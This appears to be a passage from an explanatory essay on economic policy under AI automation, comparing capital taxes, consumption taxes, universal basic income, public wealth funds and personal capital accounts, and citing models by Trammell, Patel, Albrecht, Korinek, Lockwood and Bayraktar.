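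Owners can also avoid the tax by investing elsewhere, without moving their existing machines. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she reinvests all her returns in the other. She will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years if the return is 5 percent, but in less than one year if it is 100 percent. Robot factories would not need local workers, so owners could build them almost anywhere.

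That is why Trammell and Patel want countries to coordinate. Today large countries can pressure tax havens. In 2010, the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that hid American customers. Havens stay small now because they have few workers. In an economy that runs on capital alone, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel call the hope that AI will make coordination easier "tenuous."

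Albrecht mainly considers the decades before that, when people still earn wages. He argues that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose capital earns a third of income in a Cobb-Douglas economy and, as in the earlier example, has to earn 9 percent before depreciation so that savers get 4 percent after it. If the government takes half of the return after depreciation, capital has to earn 13 percent, since savers would otherwise spend their money instead of replacing old machines. Firms can pay that much only if machines are scarcer. In the long run the capital stock shrinks by 42 percent and wages fall by 17 percent. The tax raises 8.5 percent of the original output, but workers lose wages worth 11 percent of it, so they are worse off even if they receive all the revenue. International coordination would not prevent this, because savers can avoid the tax by saving less.

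The argument depends on savers refusing to accept a lower return. In the model by Moll and colleagues, people hold less capital when returns fall but do not stop saving, so owners would bear part of the tax. Workers would gain at first, because the machines already exist when the tax begins. Albrecht adds that workers lose more when machines replace them easily. This is mainly because easy replacement raises capital's share of income as capital accumulates. A 1 percent rise in the cost of capital lowers wages by about 0.5 percent when capital earns a third of income, and about 1.5 percent when it earns 60 percent.

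These two positions mostly concern different stages. A tax on capital cannot lower wages once nobody earns any. Albrecht thinks the tax would still fail then, because capital would respond just as strongly. He is right that there would be less capital, but people who own none would have no income without a tax or charity. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection, and adds that a very small tax would be enough in such a rich world. If the US economy grew tenfold, to about $300 trillion a year, 6 percent of that would give every American about $50,000 a year. So governments would need high taxes on capital to limit the concentration of wealth and power, but not to prevent poverty.

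### Which taxes still raise money when wages shrink

Governments now get much of their revenue from taxes on wages. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that such taxes can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, taxes on wages can raise at most 50 percent of output when capital earns a third of income, and 18 percent when it earns 80 percent. American governments collect about 25 percent of GDP in taxes. Taxes on wages could not raise that much if labor's share fell below about 29 percent, even at a rate of almost 90 percent.

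Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting to consumption taxes while people still do most of the economy's spending. A constant 25 percent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as taking 20 percent of their wages and 20 percent of their existing wealth. The tax does not discourage saving, because someone who puts off a purchase for a year and invests the money at a 5 percent return can still buy 5 percent more. If the government instead took half of the return, they could buy only 2.5 percent more.

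A consumption tax is good for growth but bad for someone who has already saved. If a 25 percent tax arrived without warning, a saver with $500,000 in shares would keep every share but could buy only $400,000 worth of goods with them. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that an unexpected consumption tax is a levy on existing wealth. They set aside an open levy as impractical, partly because people could see it as expropriation.

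They also favor taxing land, radio spectrum and monopoly profits, since such taxes do not reduce investment if officials can tell these profits apart from an ordinary return. As long as labor still matters, they would tax the AI services that consumers buy rather than the chips that firms use in production, because a tax on chips discourages firms from building useful capacity.

Consumption taxes would stop working if AI systems, or a few people who already had all they wanted, owned most capital and reinvested nearly everything. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood consider a yearly tax on capital itself, with the government deciding how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people are usually assumed to discount the future, about 4 percent. If people are less willing to postpone spending and capital earns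 20 percent a year, the best tax rate is about 11 percent.

Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally, would not discourage saving after full automation. They still want to tax capital because a consumption tax would let ownership keep concentrating. The choice between the two taxes depends on whether the aim is to equalize what people can buy or how much power they have.

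### Cash, public funds and personal capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing the gains by how much control over capital they give citizens. Charity gives them none. A universal basic income gives them cash, but they can influence the capital behind it only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a public wealth fund, the government owns shares, so it can vote as a shareholder and collects dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives each person their own shares, with dividends and possibly votes that do not pass through the government.

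All three kinds of public scheme exist on a small scale.

| Kind of scheme | Example | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cash income | A trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch in Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income people |
| Public wealth fund | Alaska's Permanent Fund, built from oil revenue | $1,000 to each eligible resident in 2025 |
| Personal capital | US investment accounts for children, opened in 2026 | One deposit of $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028 |

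People who receive cash can buy capital themselves, so Trammell and Ho ask why the government should do it for them. One answer is that many would save too little. The OpenResearch trial supports this. Recipients spent about $300 more a month than a comparison group. Their financial assets and debts both grew a little, and their net worth hardly changed. But they were poor and knew the payments would end, so people with a lasting income might behave differently. Trammell and Ho also suggest that widespread ownership could protect everyone from domination by a few owners, and that a large public fund could reach private investments that small savers cannot.

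The children's accounts hold funds that track American shares, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. At a real return of 5 percent, the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by the time the child is 18, which would bring in $120 a year. A child whose parents add the full $5,000 every year ends up with about $143,000. The accounts therefore give some capital to children who would have had none, but children whose families can afford to save end up with much more. Michael and Susan Dell have pledged $250 each to 25 million children, mostly outside the richest areas, which narrows the gap slightly.

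A public fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. Paying every American $12,000 a year from a fund that spends 5 percent of its value each year would take about $82 trillion, more than the $72 trillion that all nonfinancial American companies were worth at the end of 2025. Such a fund is plausible only if AI makes capital far more valuable. Norway's fund, at roughly $2 trillion, holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, but the government uses the money for public services instead of sending out checks.

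Citizens cannot always rely on a public fund, either. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the money each year, like other spending.

Some people share Rudolf's worry that governments will neglect people whose work they no longer need, and consider a cash income the least secure option. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose work employers do not value much. As an extreme example of control, they imagine giving citizens devices that could shut down some of the machines those citizens own, which would substitute for the strike. They acknowledge this could be extremely dangerous if done badly.

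### What wider ownership changes in a model

Spreading ownership may do less for household spending than its supporters hope. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households with different skills and wealth. In the model, automation raises productivity and helps skilled workers, but it takes paid tasks from less-skilled ones and can make old equipment obsolete. Households consume 49 percent of what they would have consumed without automation in a pessimistic scenario, and 118 percent in an optimistic one.

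Ownership does not explain this difference, because domestic households receive 45 percent of the profits from automation in both scenarios. When Bayraktar raises only that share from 0 to 60 percent in the pessimistic scenario, consumption rises by just 1.5 percent. Automation's effect on skills matters far more. If automation helped less-skilled workers move up instead of pushing skilled workers down, households would consume almost twice as much at the same level of automation.

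Ownership has little effect partly because the profits from automation, after firms have paid its costs, come to only about 2 percent of output in the pessimistic scenario. Who owned AI would matter much more if its owners received a third of all income. Bayraktar's number also measures how much profit reaches domestic households as a group. Households share that profit in proportion to the wealth they already have, so the model doesn't test what would happen if a government gave capital to people who own none.

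That might be worthwhile because, in the optimistic scenario, total consumption rises by 18 percent but less-skilled households with little wealth consume 17 percent less than they would have without automation. Bayraktar places today's US economy close to the line between the two scenarios, slightly on the bad side. This placement is weak evidence, because he chose some of the key inputs himself and small changes to them reverse the result.

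### Saving when redistribution may come

Expecting a government transfer is a reason to save less, and the earlier example left out who would pay for it. If people with savings had to, the tax is a weaker reason not to save than it might seem, because heavy taxes and generous payments are likely to come together. A government that takes part of a person's shares to send everyone a large check is taking them when that person no longer badly needs them. If the government pays nothing, it probably also taxes less, so people keep more of their savings when they need them most.

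The cautious person in the earlier example, who saved 23 percent of current income given an even chance of a large transfer, would therefore still save about 23 percent if the government that paid the transfer also confiscated all savings. The saving rate would be very different if the government confiscated savings and paid nothing, as the Soviet government did to bondholders.

Rules that limit aid to people with few assets also affect who owns capital. Supplemental Security Income, an American program for poor people who are old or disabled, generally excludes a single person with more than $2,000 in assets, not counting a home. If payments to displaced workers followed similar rules, a family with a few thousand dollars in the bank could lose more in aid than its savings earned. Those rules would discourage small savers most, because someone with $500,000 would not be relying on the payments.

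Low taxes on capital today are weak evidence of what taxes will be in the 2040s. Hemel (2024), a legal scholar, argues that cutting capital taxes can reduce investment if the cuts make people doubt that low rates will last. If most voters lose their wages while a small group owns the machines, they will have a strong reason to raise taxes on that group, provided they still choose the government. Savers will therefore probably keep less of the gains from any AI boom than current tax rates suggest, though their savings could still be worth having.

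The case for private saving is probably strongest in countries with few AI companies. Trammell and Patel expect poorer countries to stop catching up once cheap labor no longer attracts investment, and they describe international redistribution as even more utopian than a global capital tax. A call-center worker in Manila cannot count on American voters to share the profits of American companies, but could receive dividends from a fund that owns those companies. However, few such workers can afford to save much, and foreign shareholders are easy to tax because they have no vote.
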